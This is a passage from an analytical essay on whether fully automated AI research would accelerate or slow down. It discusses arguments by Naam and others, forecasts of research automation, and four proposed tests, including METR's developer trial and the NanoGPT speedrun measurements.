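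*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on Noahpinion, lists Naam's main arguments: AI can still automate only short pieces of research, each increase in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, further acceleration would need exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's assessment has since weakened the last argument, at least for one company. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that each unit of progress now requires more research spending than before. Rising costs are evidence of diminishing returns, but they would also appear if a growing budget and a self-sustaining loop were both contributing to progress.

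In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam makes a more specific objection to counting copies. He argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but adds little to their ability to solve harder ones. If AI research depends on a few hard problems, the exponent l is small for AI researchers, and so r is small too. If it depends on many manageable problems, extra copies help much more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the second view. Noahpinion reports that he thinks AI research resembles the mathematics in which models have recently excelled by persistently solving easy problems. That could make progress extremely fast for a while, but it also fits the apple-picking model, in which the easy problems run out.

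Others expect the automation of research to go much further. In a September 2026 paper, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, tentatively extrapolate that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who had disputed Felten's remarks about growth in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon. But forecasts of when AI can do the research don't estimate r. If research were fully automated, AI would be improving AI, and the returns would then determine whether progress sped up or slowed down.

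### Tests that would separate the two

Four kinds of test could help. The table gives, for each, a result that would count against a self-sustaining acceleration and one that would count against a slowdown:

| Test | Against acceleration | Against a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Give some teams ten times the AI labour but no more computing power for experiments | Progress less than twice as fast | Progress more than three times as fast |
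| Give some teams a model ten index points better than the others' | Research effort rises 2.4-fold or less | Research effort rises fourfold or more |
| Repeat past research with a tenth of the computing power | The team finds few of the known improvements | The team finds nearly all of them |
| Track the computing time that AI researchers need for each further 1 percent gain | The time rises although the AI researchers improve | The time keeps falling |

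Cunningham and colleagues propose the first test, in which a company would assign people and computing power to teams at random. They expect it to be expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of people. The cheapest version is to survey managers about how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But small changes make it hard to distinguish between values of ρ. Under the formula for combining labour and computing power, with equal weights, doubling the labour speeds up research by 41 percent if ρ is 0 and by 33 percent if ρ is −1. With ten times the labour, research is 3.2 times as fast in the first case and 1.8 times as fast in the second. Even a good result would only rule out the compute bottleneck, since ideas could still get harder to find too quickly for returns to accelerate.

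The table's limits for the second test come from the calibration above, since 1.09^10 is about 2.4 and 1.15^10 is about 4. Models only one point apart would give factors of 1.09 and 1.15, which are too close to tell apart in a trial. METR (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task and estimated that returning developers finished 18 percent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. For new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent faster. METR believes the true benefit was probably larger, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain tended to drop out. Offering everyone a model and varying only its quality might reduce this problem. The trial would also have to measure finished research instead of individual programming tasks.

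Repeating past research is a poor test when the researchers already know the improvements they are supposed to rediscover and the models' training data include them. A fair test would need a model whose training data end before the discoveries. Even then, it would show only how much computing power the old discoveries required, and the next ones may need larger experiments. A slowdown in chip supply would be a useful natural experiment. If research compute stopped growing for a year or two and algorithms kept improving as fast as before, the sceptics' case about computing power would be much weaker.

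METR has begun to collect data for the fourth test. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR put a 1 percent gain at about 16 hours of human work, or 2,500 dollars, based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model. METR then let six AI models start from the March 2026 record, each with a budget of up to 10,000 dollars, and they made only small contributions.

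This figure would help distinguish the two cases only as part of a series, with the best agents of the day repeating the attempt on the same hardware. The differences could be small. In the examples with r at 0.8 and 1.2, the time for a 1 percent gain rises or falls by only about 7 percent with each doubling of efficiency. Over a 33-fold improvement, it would rise by about 42 percent or fall by about 30 percent. An estimate from two interviews is too rough to detect such changes, so METR would need many projects or much better records of the work.

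Companies could provide much of the missing evidence without running an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems. Economists could then weight the growth of each input by its share of spending and calculate how much of a company's acceleration came from buying more inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on running AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not disclose the share itself.
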